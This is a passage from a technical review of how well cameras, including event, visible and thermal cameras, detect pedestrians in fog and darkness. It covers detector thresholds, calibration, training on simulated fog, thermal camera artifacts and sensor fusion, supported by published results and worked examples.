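Few direct tests exist. Pattyn, Edstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Event-based sensing for the detection of modulated signals in degraded visual environments*, pointed an event camera through Sandia's table-top fog chamber at an optical chopper, a bladed wheel that interrupted the view 15 times a second. The software measured the time between events at each pixel and looked for the most common frequency. It counted a detection when that frequency was more than three times as common as the next for over five consecutive time steps.

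The chopper became detectable once the fog let through about 15% of visible light, which at an MOR of 50 m corresponds to a distance of 32 m. This fits the event rule, since a black blade against a background as bright as the fog would change the logarithm of brightness by 0.16, enough to trigger an event at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.25. The chopper also repeats its signal 15 times a second, which makes it far easier to pick out of noise than a pedestrian who crosses once. The paper claims a distinct advantage over frame cameras in fog, although it compared its result only with earlier studies of stationary targets. It also predicts that both kinds of camera will eventually reach a similar limit, because the fog scatters the light before it reaches either.

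*Evaluating Event-Based Vision Sensing in Rain and Fog* (2025) varied rain, fog, light and distance under controlled conditions and measured how many events per second the camera produced. Larger raindrops affected this rate more than heavier rain did, and careful settings reduced their effect. But the event rate does not show whether a detector would find a person, and in rain many of the events come from the drops.

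Brödermann and colleagues (2024) came closest to a road test in *MUSES*, collecting 2,500 labelled driving scenes, 583 of them in fog. They trained networks to label every pixel and separate individual objects, and scored both tasks together by panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better.

| Condition | Visible camera | Visible and event cameras | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
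| Clear | 48.8 | 52.1 | 3.3 |
| Fog | 46.5 | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| Day | 49.4 | 51.7 | 2.3 |
| Night | 39.4 | 42.2 | 2.8 |

Events helped in fog, but slightly less than in clear weather, which suggests that they add a little information in all conditions and are not particularly good at seeing through fog. Some of the gain may also come from the combined network's larger size, since it has a second feature extractor. The scores cover all classes together, including road and buildings, and do not measure how many pedestrians the events helped to find.

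There is no detection score for event cameras in smoke. *Synergistic Event-SVE Imaging for Quantitative Propellant Combustion Diagnostics* (2026), a study of burning rocket fuel, found that drifting, semi-transparent smoke triggers events that look like particles. The study needed images from a second camera to decide which events to keep. Smoke on a road would obscure a pedestrian much as fog does, and its moving edges could also trigger false events.

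### Turning events into detections

*PEOD* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts events into images that a standard detector can process. It divides each 33-millisecond window of events into ten slices, then separately counts the events that signal increases and decreases in brightness at each pixel in each slice. This gives a stack of 20 images, which the network processes much as it would a colour photograph, but with 20 channels instead of three.

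The 33-millisecond window is as long as the gap between frames of a visible camera that takes 30 images a second. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, the most accurate event detector needed another 38.7 milliseconds for processing, compared with 5.4 for a fast detector working on visible images. An edge at the start of the window is therefore detected about 70 milliseconds later, compared with at most about 40 for the visible system.

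The other obstacle is a shortage of labelled data. People find it hard to draw boxes on a cloud of dots, and a parked car may not appear in it, so many collections take their labels from a visible camera alongside. *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera* (2020) introduced the first large driving collection, with 25 million boxes mapped over from ordinary images. Anything the visible camera missed in the dark is therefore likely to be missing from the labels too. For *When Pedestrian Detection Meets Multi-Modal Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had to record and label their own pairs of event and colour images of pedestrians. They produced about 9,600 pairs, compared with 250,000 images in the older Caltech collection of colour street images.

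Newer recordings are easing the shortage. Cho and colleagues provide labelled scenes that their test car recorded in varied weather. Bisulco, Wang and colleagues (*OctoSense*, 2026) provide 59 hours of driving recorded with similar sensors, and train networks on it without labels.

### Reacting between two images

Driver-assistance cameras take 30 to 45 images a second, which leaves gaps of 22 to 33 milliseconds in which the car records nothing. A faster camera shortens the gaps but produces more data. Gehrig and Scaramuzza's landmark paper in *Nature* instead pairs a slower visible camera, at 20 images a second, with an event camera that covers the gaps.

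The detector has two parts. A conventional network processes each image and passes its output to a second network, which processes the events. In the second network, each event is a point in space and time, linked to at most 16 neighbours. When a new event arrives, the network updates only the few values it affects and reuses the rest. The image network also supplies an initial estimate of the bounding boxes, so the detector does not lose a stationary car that triggers no events.

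On the team's driving recordings, a detector using only images lost 10.8 points of mAP over the 50 milliseconds after an image, because objects had moved away from their detected boxes. Assuming each object kept moving in a straight line cut the loss to 6.4 points. With events, the score instead rose by 0.7 points over the same 50 milliseconds. The pair of cameras had a perceptual latency of 0.2 milliseconds, the same as a camera taking 5,000 images a second, and produced 64.9 megabits a second, only 4% more than a camera taking 45 images a second.

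Perceptual latency is the delay before a change appears in the sensor's output, and does not include the time needed to compute a detection. The network needs about ten thousand times fewer operations than competing networks, but it ran only 3.7 times as fast, and further gains would depend on specialised chips, according to the paper. An ordinary camera at 120 images a second came within 0.2 points of the hybrid's score, but produced more than twice as much data. The event camera therefore adds very little accuracy for a carmaker whose system can handle the extra data.

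The scores also omit the case that matters most for safety, an object that appears suddenly. The paper opens with the example of a pedestrian who does this, but the test between images excluded objects that appeared or disappeared during the gap. Example pictures show events revealing such objects early, but the paper does not report how often this happens. It also does not give separate scores for darkness or fog.

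### Detecting people in the dark

Cui and colleagues mounted an event camera and a visible camera behind a windscreen with a shared beam splitter, which made a fairer comparison at night possible. Their dataset has more than 130 driving sequences, some so dark that the average brightness of the visible image is below 1 on a scale of 255. The best event detector they tested had an mAP of 22.9, and the best visible detector had 21.8.

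Feng and Zhou later compared a stronger event detector, first trained on the 2020 driving collection, with a larger visible detector trained on the same scenes. The table shows their results for frames where at least 95% of the visible image was nearly black.

| Low-light frames | Visible | Event |
|---|---|---|
| AP, detections with confidence of at least 0.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 |
| AP, all detections | 24.5 | 27.7 |
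| People found | 38% | 69% |
| People smaller than 32 × 32 pixels found | 3% | 30% |
| Medium-size objects found, nearly still in the image | 43% | 66% |
| Medium-size objects found, moving over 20 pixels per frame | 19% | 60% |

The cameras had 25 mm lenses, which give a much narrower view than those on Cho and colleagues' car. By simple lens geometry, an adult in full view counts as small (less than 32 × 32 pixels) only beyond about 150 m. The event camera therefore found some people at more than twice the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road, where the visible camera found almost none. In the dark, higher speed made little difference to the event detector, but the visible detector lost more than half its detections of medium-size objects, which is consistent with motion blur from a long exposure.

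The comparison favors the event camera in several ways. In dark scenes, the annotators drew their boxes on grey images reconstructed from the events. Feng and Zhou note that this makes the labels independent of the visible camera, but the labels still depend on the event camera, so a pedestrian who triggered no events got no box and did not count as a miss. The visible camera was also a general-purpose model that lost half its light to the beam splitter, and its five-megapixel images were reduced to a width of 1,280 pixels for the detector.

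False alarms are a bigger concern for braking. Over the whole test set, 78% of the visible detector's boxes with a confidence above 0.1 were correct, compared with only 22% of the event detector's. The shares of people found, 38% and 69%, were measured at the same confidence threshold for both detectors, so the gap would probably be smaller at equal rates of false alarms. Even so, the event detector had a higher AP for people in the dark, at 66.8 against 48.5 at 50% overlap. In well-lit frames, the visible camera was slightly better at detecting people.

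To separate the effect of darkness from differences between scenes, Feng and Zhou darkened six brighter sequences in software. When they cut the light by a factor of 64, the visible detector kept 36% of its AP. The event detector kept 77 to 80% of its AP when the simulated darkness only removed events, but far less when the noise stayed at its daytime level. Removing 70% of the events lowered the event detector's AP from 42.7 to 29.9, and adding a little noise alone lowered it to 38.4, but doing both lowered it much further, to 13.9. Their noise model is simple, so the size of the drop in a real camera is uncertain.

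An event camera cannot find pedestrians on a road with no light at all, because it works by detecting changes in light. The night streets in these recordings had headlamps and often street lamps. On an unlit country road, an event camera's range depends on how far the headlamps reach, whereas a thermal camera's does not.

### Seeing farther or reacting sooner?

In the earlier example of a car at 100 km/h that detects a pedestrian only 50 m away, detecting the pedestrian from farther away helps more than reducing delay. Removing a 50-millisecond gap between images lowers the impact speed from 59 to 57 km/h. If events also spared the software from waiting for several images to confirm a detection, saving 0.3 seconds in total, the impact speed would be 44 km/h. Even with no delay, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, whereas detecting the pedestrian 19 m earlier would avoid the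 crash.

The measured benefit of event cameras in low visibility is therefore mostly longer range on dark roads with some light, where a visible camera's picture is noisy or blurred. In daytime fog, their range should be no longer than a good visible camera's and is probably shorter, although that rests on the event rule and a few small tests. Their faster response helps most when someone steps out at close range, in fog as in clear air, provided the contrast is still high enough for the pixels to fire.

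## How do trained detectors fail when the image degrades?

Fog and darkness can remove contrast before an image reaches the detector, but a detector can also miss a pedestrian whose outline the camera did record. In that case, retraining the detector may be enough. If the camera never recorded the outline, detecting the pedestrian requires another sensor, more light or a shorter distance.

### What the camera lost and what the network ignores

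Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, isolated the effect of fog by testing a detector on the same scenes with and without it. They recorded 666 scenes of 20 seconds each in a driving simulator, half of them at night. The simulator gives the distance to every pixel, so they could use Koschmieder's law to add fog to each scene at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. They labelled cars, vans, lorries and buses up to 100 m away, but no pedestrians.

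A YOLOv8-m detector trained on clear images had an mAP of 69.2 at 50% overlap on clear test images. The table gives its scores in fog, with 7,188 test images at each fog level.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear images, fog removed by software before detection | Trained on fog of the same density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 56.1 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| 100 m | 45.9 | 55.9 | 71.6 |
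| 50 m | 27.2 | 43.8 | 64.7 |

In the densest fog, the detector trained on clear weather lost 42 points. Training on fog recovered 37.5 of them, leaving about a tenth of the loss. The share of vehicles found fell from 62% to 25%, and fog training brought it back to 59%. At 100 m, the fog-trained detector beat the clear-weather score. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the fog fading the distracting background while every labelled vehicle is still near enough to make out.

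The unrecoverable share is probably larger on a real road. Koschmieder's formula doesn't include sensor noise, so a difference of two or three grey levels is preserved in a simulated image, but noise can hide it in a real one.

### How a dim pedestrian becomes no pedestrian

A detector's first layers respond to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If fog cuts a pedestrian's contrast to a tenth, these layers produce roughly a tenth of their usual signal. Later layers compare that signal with constants fixed during training, and the result becomes the confidence score.

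A toy detector with a single input shows what follows. Let c be the share of contrast that remains, and let the detector compute

z = 3.9c − 2.5, confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In clear air, c is 1, z is 1.4 and the confidence is 0.80. For a pedestrian at distance d in fog with an MOR of 50 m, c = exp(−0.06d). The software discards every box that scores below 0.25, the default threshold in YOLOv8.

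| Distance | Contrast left | Confidence | Box at a threshold of 0.25? | Box at a threshold of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 9% | 0.10 | no | yes |
| 28 m | 19% | 0.15 | no | yes |
| 20 m | 30% | 0.21 | no | yes |
| 15 m | 41% | 0.29 | yes | yes |

The first box passes the threshold when the pedestrian is about 17 m away. Until then, the threshold removes the low-scoring boxes, so the braking software receives an empty list. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 28 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 45 km/h. With the threshold at 0.10, the same network and images would have produced a box at about 43 m, early enough for the car to stop.

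Real networks are far more complicated, but they fail in a similar way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detection while increasing fog in controlled steps. The fog mostly caused missed drones and hardly shifted the remaining boxes. The share of drones found fell from 92% in clear air to 38% in moderate fog, while the remaining boxes still overlapped the true ones by about 75% on average.

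Lowering a detector's threshold finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, using a large YOLOv8 detector that they did not retrain. They aimed to miss at most 20% of objects. On real photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather met the target, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

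Night was much worse. On a large American driving dataset, detectors using a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the target again produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for. Even at a threshold of 0.001, 11 to 18% of objects had no matching box, so no threshold could have recovered them.

Taylor and colleagues also derive the best threshold for a given preference. Suppose a carmaker accepts λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and a box has probability p of being a real object. Keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average, while deleting it does as much harm as λp false alarms, so the software should keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). A threshold of 0.25 corresponds to accepting only three false alarms per avoided miss. A carmaker willing to accept 30 should set it near 0.03, if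 the scores are true probabilities. Once they had fixed λ, using a separate threshold for each type of weather changed the combined total of false alarms and misses, with each miss counted as λ false alarms, by no more than 3%. Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without making the network better at detection.

### Late detections, lost tracks and wrong distances

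Cars rarely act on a single image. A tracker program links boxes from successive images into one moving object, estimates its speed and drops it after several images without a box. If the tracker requires three detections in a row to confirm an object, and the detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of images, each independently of the last, the tracker needs about four images on average. If the detection rate falls to 40%, it needs about 24, which takes 0.8 seconds at 30 images a second. A car at 60 km/h travels 14 m in that time.

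In real footage, detectors tend to miss the same object in several images in a row, because consecutive images are nearly identical. The software therefore starts tracking some dim pedestrians quickly and never tracks others. When a track breaks, the software also loses its estimate of where the person is heading.

Detecting only part of a person can put the person at the wrong distance, because software using a single camera estimates distance partly from the size of the detection box. In the visible camera on Cho and colleagues' test car, a person 1.7 m tall covers about 94 pixels at 28 m. If the low beams light only the legs and the detector draws a box 47 pixels high, the box height implies a distance of 56 m. Software can also use the point where the feet meet the road, but that fails when the shoes and trousers are too dark to detect.

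In simulated approaches to a stop sign, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the sun's height affected detection more than any other weather setting. When a parked vehicle partly hid the sign, detection came too late for a safe approach at 30 mph (48 km/h).

### The training gap

Most driving images show clear days, so images taken in fog or at night differ from those a detector learned from. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect by training five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and testing them on real roads in other conditions.

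In fog the detectors lost at most 3% of their mAP, but at night they lost 50 to 63%. For pedestrians the losses were 9 to 13% in fog and 35 to 49% at night. The small loss in fog does not contradict *FogDrive*, because nobody measured the density of the real fog. It may have been thin, and thin fog hardly affects objects in a town street. The foggy images contain only 238 people and come from a different collection than the clear ones, so differences in roads or cameras may hide part of the loss.

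One of the five detectors, YOLO11m, found 55% of people in clear weather, 45% in fog and 36% at night. In all three conditions, 72 to 75% of its person boxes were correct, so it failed by missing people, as expected from the threshold example. Faster R-CNN, an older design, also produced many false objects. In clear weather, 48% of its car boxes were correct. At night only 18% were, which is more than four false boxes for every correct one.

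More foggy training images would help, but they are scarce, partly because fewer people and vehicles are out in fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) had 1,140 labelled images of real fog available, compared with 270,000 clear images. Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage by restoring degraded images, simulating fog, training a model for each fog density, and automatically labelling images of real bad weather.

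### Restoring the image or simulating the fog

Restoration removes the fog's veil from the image before detection, so the carmaker can keep the existing detector. In Panwar and colleagues' tests, the best restoration method recovered 40 to 50% of the detection performance lost to fog, but retraining the detector on fog did better at every density. The dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training, was the best or nearly the best restoration method throughout. It assumes that nearly every small patch of a clear outdoor picture contains a pixel that is dark in at least one colour. Fog brightens even the darkest value in a patch, so the software uses that value to estimate the veil, subtracts it from the image and stretches the contrast of what is left.

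A modern neural network that the team trained on its own simulated fog reproduced the clear images far more faithfully but gave no better detections. Restoration uses the same pixels as the detector, so it cannot add anything the camera failed to record. It is also judged on natural colours and textures, whereas a detector depends more on outlines.

Simulating fog makes it possible to train a detector on foggy images without collecting them in real fog. Mohamed and Huang's software, *Clear2Fog*, estimates the distance to each pixel of an ordinary photograph and applies Koschmieder's law to add fog. They used it on Waymo's driving images to make one training set with visibility fixed at 150 m and another with visibilities from 50 to 300 m. In simulated fog, a detector trained on 75% of the mixed set did about as well as one trained on the whole fixed set, so varying the visibility partly made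 up for having fewer images.

They then tested the detectors on real fog, without further training:

| Training images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 6.5 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 6.3 |
| Simulated fog, 50–300 m | 5.9 |
| Real fog only | 25.5 |

Pretraining on simulated fog helped only when the team then trained the detector on real fog at ten times the usual learning rate. This raised the score to between 25.7 and 26.7, depending on the simulated set. At the usual learning rate, pretraining made the detector slightly worse than training on real fog alone.

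The real fog images also came from a different region than the Waymo images, so part of the gap between 6 and 25 is not due to fog. The best gain, about one point, was measured on a test set of roughly 170 images. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about studies that both train and test on simulated fog, including *FogDrive*. More realistic images do not necessarily train a detector better, either. In side-by-side comparisons, people judged *Clear2Fog* images more realistic than an older method's 93% of the time, but the older images prepared the detector at least as well.

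### A separate model for each fog density

Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, also added simulated fog to Waymo images. They trained five copies of the detector YOLOv12m on 8,100 images each, one copy on clear images and four on fog of different densities. The table shows each copy's recall for labelled objects within 100 m, on 4,800 images with the densest fog, which has an extinction coefficient of 0.12 per metre (an MOR of 25 m).

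| Training images | Recall at an MOR of 25 m |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.076 |
| MOR 100 m | 0.225 |
| MOR 50 m | 0.242 |
| MOR 33 m | 0.254 |
| MOR 25 m | 0.232 |

Most of the rise from 0.076 to 0.232 came from training on fog of any density, though Chaar and Weidl present it as evidence for specialised models. In their table, all three copies trained on lighter fog did about as well as the one trained on the densest fog, or better. Training on the densest fog may even hurt, since many of its labelled objects have faded completely and the network can learn nothing from them. Chaar and Weidl concede that three models might suffice.

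A recall of 0.232 means the detector misses 77 of every 100 labelled objects. The danger depends on which ones it misses. Suppose the objects are spread evenly from 0 to 100 m. A detector that finds everything within 23 m and nothing beyond would have a recall of 0.23, and a car using it could drive at up to about 53 km/h on a dry road, or 37 km/h on a slippery one, and still stop in time. A detector that finds 23% of objects at every distance would have the same recall but would be unsafe at any useful speed.

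At a meteorological optical range of 25 m, contrast at 100 m falls to a few millionths of its clear-air value, so no camera of this kind could find the farthest objects. But the fog-trained copies of the detector probably missed some people nearby too, since the clear-weather copy found only 36% of objects in clear images. Judging safety requires recall for pedestrians alone, measured by distance.

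### Labelling real bad weather automatically

A large model that is too slow to run in a car can label real images for training a small, fast detector. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) did this in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* with SAM3, a general image model that finds objects from a text description. They kept about 156,000 images from drives on campus, highway, residential and rural routes in fog, rain, snow and several kinds of light. They labelled 750 by hand for testing and used SAM3 to label others for training.

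On the hand-labelled images, a standard YOLOv8 detector scored an mAP of 34.2, averaged over overlap thresholds, and SAM3 scored 56.1. Training YOLOv8 on SAM3's labels raised its score to 50.2 overall, and from 16.8 to 45.5 for fog on the highway. The hardest condition was an unlit highway at night, where even SAM3 scored only 26.8.

This is the most promising of the four remedies, because it uses real weather and takes little labour, but the size of the gain is less certain. The training and test images came from the same drives, sampled twice a second, so some may be nearly identical. The team also discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5, so YOLOv8's starting score may be poor partly because some correct boxes were thrown out. Pedestrians that SAM3 cannot find get no label, a problem Bouzoulas and colleagues avoided by taking their labels from a thermal camera.

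### Failures inside the thermal camera

With thermal cameras, some failures arise before the detector receives the image. According to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, software generally cannot recover contrast lost when the sensor's full measurements are reduced to 256 grey levels.

*The Heat is On*, a 2026 security conference paper by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, examined three steps of this processing on three cameras used in vehicles and drones. The first is automatic contrast adjustment. Most of a road scene lies within a narrow range of temperatures, so spreading grey levels evenly from coldest to hottest would waste most of them. Many automotive cameras therefore give extra levels to common temperatures, up to a set limit. When the temperatures in a scene vary widely, none may be common enough to reach the limit, and the camera reverts to a nearly even spread.

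When a thermal camera rescales its grey levels to the temperatures in view, one hot object can dim everyone else in the picture, even if it is much cooler than a fire. Suppose the background is at 10°C, a pedestrian's clothes are at 25°C and the hottest thing in view is at 40°C. If grey levels follow temperature evenly in an 8-bit image, the pedestrian differs from the background by about 128 levels. If a lorry's exhaust at 150°C comes into view, the difference shrinks to about 27 levels, roughly a fifth of the original contrast, and the detector's score for the pedestrian may fall below a fixed threshold. Unlike thermal crossover, this can hide a person who is much warmer than the background.

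The conditions for this are common. With the limit set at 2,500, which is within the usual range, 19% of the images in a FLIR driving dataset fell below it, as did 35% and 61% of the images in two other thermal datasets. Adding a strong heat source to the FLIR images in software reduced pedestrian mAP by 50%. With improved processing, the drop was only 4%.

The second step is recalibration. The pixels of a thermal camera drift as it warms and cools, so the camera corrects them every few minutes. Some cameras close a shutter to do this, which interrupts the picture. If the interruption lasts half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m without a new thermal image. Cameras without a shutter estimate the correction from the scene. If the sun or another hot object stays in one part of the view, the camera may treat its heat as drift. When the object leaves, the camera subtracts too much there,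 leaving a false patch until the next correction minutes later. Detectors in the team's tests identified these patches as obstacles.

In a thermal camera, heat from a bright source can reflect between the lens surfaces and form a faint ghost image on the opposite side of the picture. The ghost can keep the shape of its source, so a detector may report a person who is not there. Such reflections in a visible camera usually take the shape of the lens opening instead.

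The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) stresses that heat sources already in the surroundings can trigger these faults. However, the researchers measured error rates with sources they had placed or simulated, so the rates do not show how often sunlight or an exhaust hides a pedestrian in ordinary traffic.

### An empty list does not mean an empty road

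A detector returns an empty list both when the road is clear and when fog hides everyone on it. Ordinary training does not teach the network to distinguish the two, because the labels mark only people and vehicles. Everything else counts as background, whether dry asphalt or fog.

An empty list of detections looks the same whether the detector misses few pedestrians or most of them, but the chance that someone is there differs greatly. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead in one of every 100 situations. When the list is empty, the chance that someone is there is about 1 in 1,000 if the detector misses 10% of pedestrians and about 1 in 130 if it misses 77%.

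Confidence scores can become unreliable when the image degrades. A detector is calibrated when boxes that score 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, but under distribution shift the scores can become too high or too low (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Taylor and colleagues found them too low in fog. Among boxes that their correction model rated about 9% likely to be real objects, about 17% were real.

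Mahin and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping boxes with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its boxes that were correct. For the three YOLO detectors, the error stayed at about 0.02 or below in all weather. For Faster R-CNN it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. A detector with a low calibration error can still miss many pedestrians, because the error is calculated only from the boxes it draws. At night, YOLO11m had a calibration error of 0.014 but missed 64% of the people.

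*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) notes that corrections to a detector's uncertainty estimates fail when conditions differ from those they were fitted to, and proposes a correction that depends on how densely the training data cover similar detections. Other systems run several networks at once and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If all the networks were trained on clear images, however, they may all miss the same pedestrian or vehicle in fog and so show no disagreement.

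A visibility monitor rates the quality of an image separately from the objects in it. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor that outputs a health index, which is near 1 for a good image and near 0 for a useless one. In tests on ordinary driving images with twelve kinds of artificial damage added at controlled strengths, the index fell steadily as the damage increased, with an average error of 0.064. The paper also tests whether the monitor's warning came before a YOLOv8 detector failed, which is what matters for a car. However, the results may not carry over to real damage, and a car would still need a rule for turning the index into a decision.

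The most direct decision is to limit the car's speed. If a maker has shown that its detector finds pedestrians at 25 m in fog of a given density, the car should go no faster than the speed from which it can stop in 25 m. Ding and colleagues' method of estimating fog density from a moving car could supply the density for a visible camera, but not for a thermal camera, because Shields found that fog density does not predict extinction in the thermal band. Tesla's degradation detection is a commercial version of the same idea.

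A monitor can also compare sensors. The *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) runs separate camera and lidar detectors, issues a warning when the objects they detect within a zone around the vehicle don't match, and can switch to a mode with a lower top speed. It gives no warning if both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

In *Lost in Fog* (2026), large driving models that combine images and language still produced fluent explanations of their decisions in fog, but the explanations no longer matched the image. A monitor that looked for changes in these explanations caught 77% of the failures in light fog but only 60% in heavy fog. It also compared each foggy image with a clear version, which a car on the road would not have.

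For *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote over 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real driving scenes, many in fog, rain, snow or sleet. They gave the models the camera image with lidar and radar data drawn as pictures. Some questions ask whether a given sensor can observe a particular object fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Skill | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
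|---|---|---|
| Judging what the sensors can observe | 41.9 | 54.7 |
| Locating objects and relating them to each other | 61.0 | 88.0 |
| Identifying the risky object or area | 53.3 | 68.3 |
| Choosing a cautious response | 92.2 | 99.8 |

The models nearly always chose the cautious answer but were poor at identifying what they could not observe. A model can score well on the last line by choosing the cautious answer every time, but a car that did this would constantly slow down. Gemini may lead partly because Yan and colleagues used it to refine the labels and questions before people checked them. Both models are older than the best available today.

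In any weather, GPT-5 and Gemini were bad at judging what the sensors can observe, perhaps because nobody had trained them to do it. On the questions about a single sensor, GPT-5 scored 39.6 in normal weather and 37.8 in fog, and Gemini scored 56.2 and 57.4. When Yan and colleagues trained a small open model on questions about what sensors can observe, including many from bad weather, its score for this kind of judgment rose from 43.7 to 65.3, higher than either large model's.

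## Does combining sensors make detection reliable?

Thermal and visible cameras often fail for different reasons, so a car with both should miss fewer people than a car with only one. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, reduces misses in many tests. But a fused detector can also do worse than its better camera alone, and a second sensor does not help when the same condition makes both fail.

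### Joining the sensors early, midway or late

On a clear night, a pedestrian in a dark coat might be standing next to a parked car on an unlit road, beyond the reach of the headlamps. The visible image shows the car's reflectors as bright points and hardly anything of the pedestrian. The thermal image shows the pedestrian as a small warm shape, but the car has cooled to air temperature and barely stands out.

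Early fusion combines the images before detection. The thermal image is stretched to match the visible camera's pixel grid and added as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. A single network processes all four, so its first layer can learn that a patch with little light and a lot of heat may be a person. This needs little computing, but noise from the dark visible image mixes with the thermal signal from the first layer on.

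Intermediate fusion first passes each image through a feature extractor, which turns it into a grid of numbers describing edges and shapes. *Admoab-DETR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose finest grid has one cell per 8 × 8 pixels. The network joins the two grids cell by cell, and a shared last stage draws the boxes. In the night scene, the thermal features are strong in the pedestrian's cells and the visible features around the reflectors, so the last stage receives evidence for both.

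Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their boxes. Suppose the thermal detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 and the visible one gives 0.1. If the software keeps any box that scores above 0.25 from either detector, it keeps the pedestrian, along with both detectors' false alarms above that threshold. If it averages the scores, the pedestrian gets 0.45. If it treats the scores as independent evidence and multiplies their odds, the combined odds are (0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, which is a confidence of 0.31. The visible detector's low score counts against the pedestrian, even though darkness caused it.

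Zhang and colleagues compared these designs with their own network, MMPedestron, which accepts any combination of visible, thermal, depth, lidar and event data. The scores are AP for pedestrians, averaged over overlap thresholds.

| Method | Visible and thermal | Visible and lidar | Visible and event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 53.6 | 54.4 | 47.4 |
| Intermediate fusion, adding the features | 57.2 | 61.5 | 61.1 |
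| Late fusion | 54.8 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| MMPedestron | 72.6 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| MMPedestron before multi-sensor training, visible images only | 50.0 | 59.5 | 71.9 |

Early fusion did worst of the three standard designs everywhere, but another intermediate design in the same comparison did as badly. Training mattered more than the stage at which the network combines the sensors. The network in the last row, which had learned from roughly 200,000 ordinary photographs and received no event data, beat every standard fusion method on the visible and event images by more than ten points. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Optimizing Multispectral Object Detection* that a well-trained single-camera network can sometimes outperform an elaborate two-camera one. A fusion paper that compares its network only with weakly trained single-camera networks therefore overstates what the second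 sensor adds.

### Parallax, timing and unequal resolution

Two cameras mounted apart on a car view a pedestrian from slightly different angles. If software aligns their images for distant objects, a nearer object appears shifted by fb/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and d the distance to the object. For a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 50° lens, f is about 690, so if the cameras are 20 cm apart, the shift is 5 pixels at 28 m and 2 pixels at 69 m.

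The displacement and the pedestrian's width in the image both shrink in proportion to distance, so moving further away doesn't reduce the misalignment relative to the pedestrian. Someone half a metre wide covers 0.5f/d pixels, so a 20 cm gap between the cameras always displaces them by 40% of their width. The two bounding boxes then overlap by only 43% (intersection over union), too little to count as a match. A thermal camera in the grille, 0.7 m below a visible camera behind the windscreen, has the same problem vertically, since 0.7 m is about 40% of an adult's height.

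Software can correct parallax if each object's distance is available, for instance from lidar. Cho and colleagues do this for 3D detection, but for 2D detection they align the cameras as if everything were infinitely far away, which leaves nearby objects misaligned between the images.

Timing errors have a similar effect. The visible camera takes 10 images a second and the thermal camera 30, so without a common trigger the nearest thermal image can be 17 milliseconds away. If the car turns at 20 degrees a second, that gap shifts the image by 4 pixels with the 50° lens above, nearly the width of a person at 69 m.

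In *Shifting Focus by Reliability*, Shi, Li and He (2026) measured the effect of such misalignment by shifting otherwise aligned visible and thermal images against each other. With no shift, an intermediate-fusion detector had an mAP of 82.8 at 50% overlap. A shift of 2 pixels lowered it to 78.3, 4 pixels to 61.4, 8 pixels to 28.5 and 16 pixels to 9.6. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because a box drawn around a displaced small object no longer overlaps the label by half, but a braking system would have the same difficulty locating the person.

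Combining sensors with unequal resolution requires another compromise. The visible camera on Cho and colleagues' car has 15 times as many pixels as the thermal one. To save computing, they reduced the visible images to a quarter of their resolution and the event images to half before fusing them in three dimensions, but kept the thermal images at full resolution. If the reduction applies to each side of the image, the person at 69 m who was 38 pixels tall in the visible image would be only about 9 pixels tall, and the visible camera would lose its main advantage, higher resolution, before the sensors are compared.

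### Deciding which sensor to trust

A fused network should rely more on the thermal camera at night and more on the visible camera when the background is as warm as a person. The illumination-aware detector from 2018 estimates how well lit the visible image is and weights the two cameras accordingly. This works in darkness but not in daytime fog, because the fog is bright.

Newer networks learn the weights from the features themselves. Li, Jia and colleagues' detector computes two weights for each cell of its finest grid, which always add up to 1, so

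F = w(thermal) × X(thermal) + w(visible) × X(visible)

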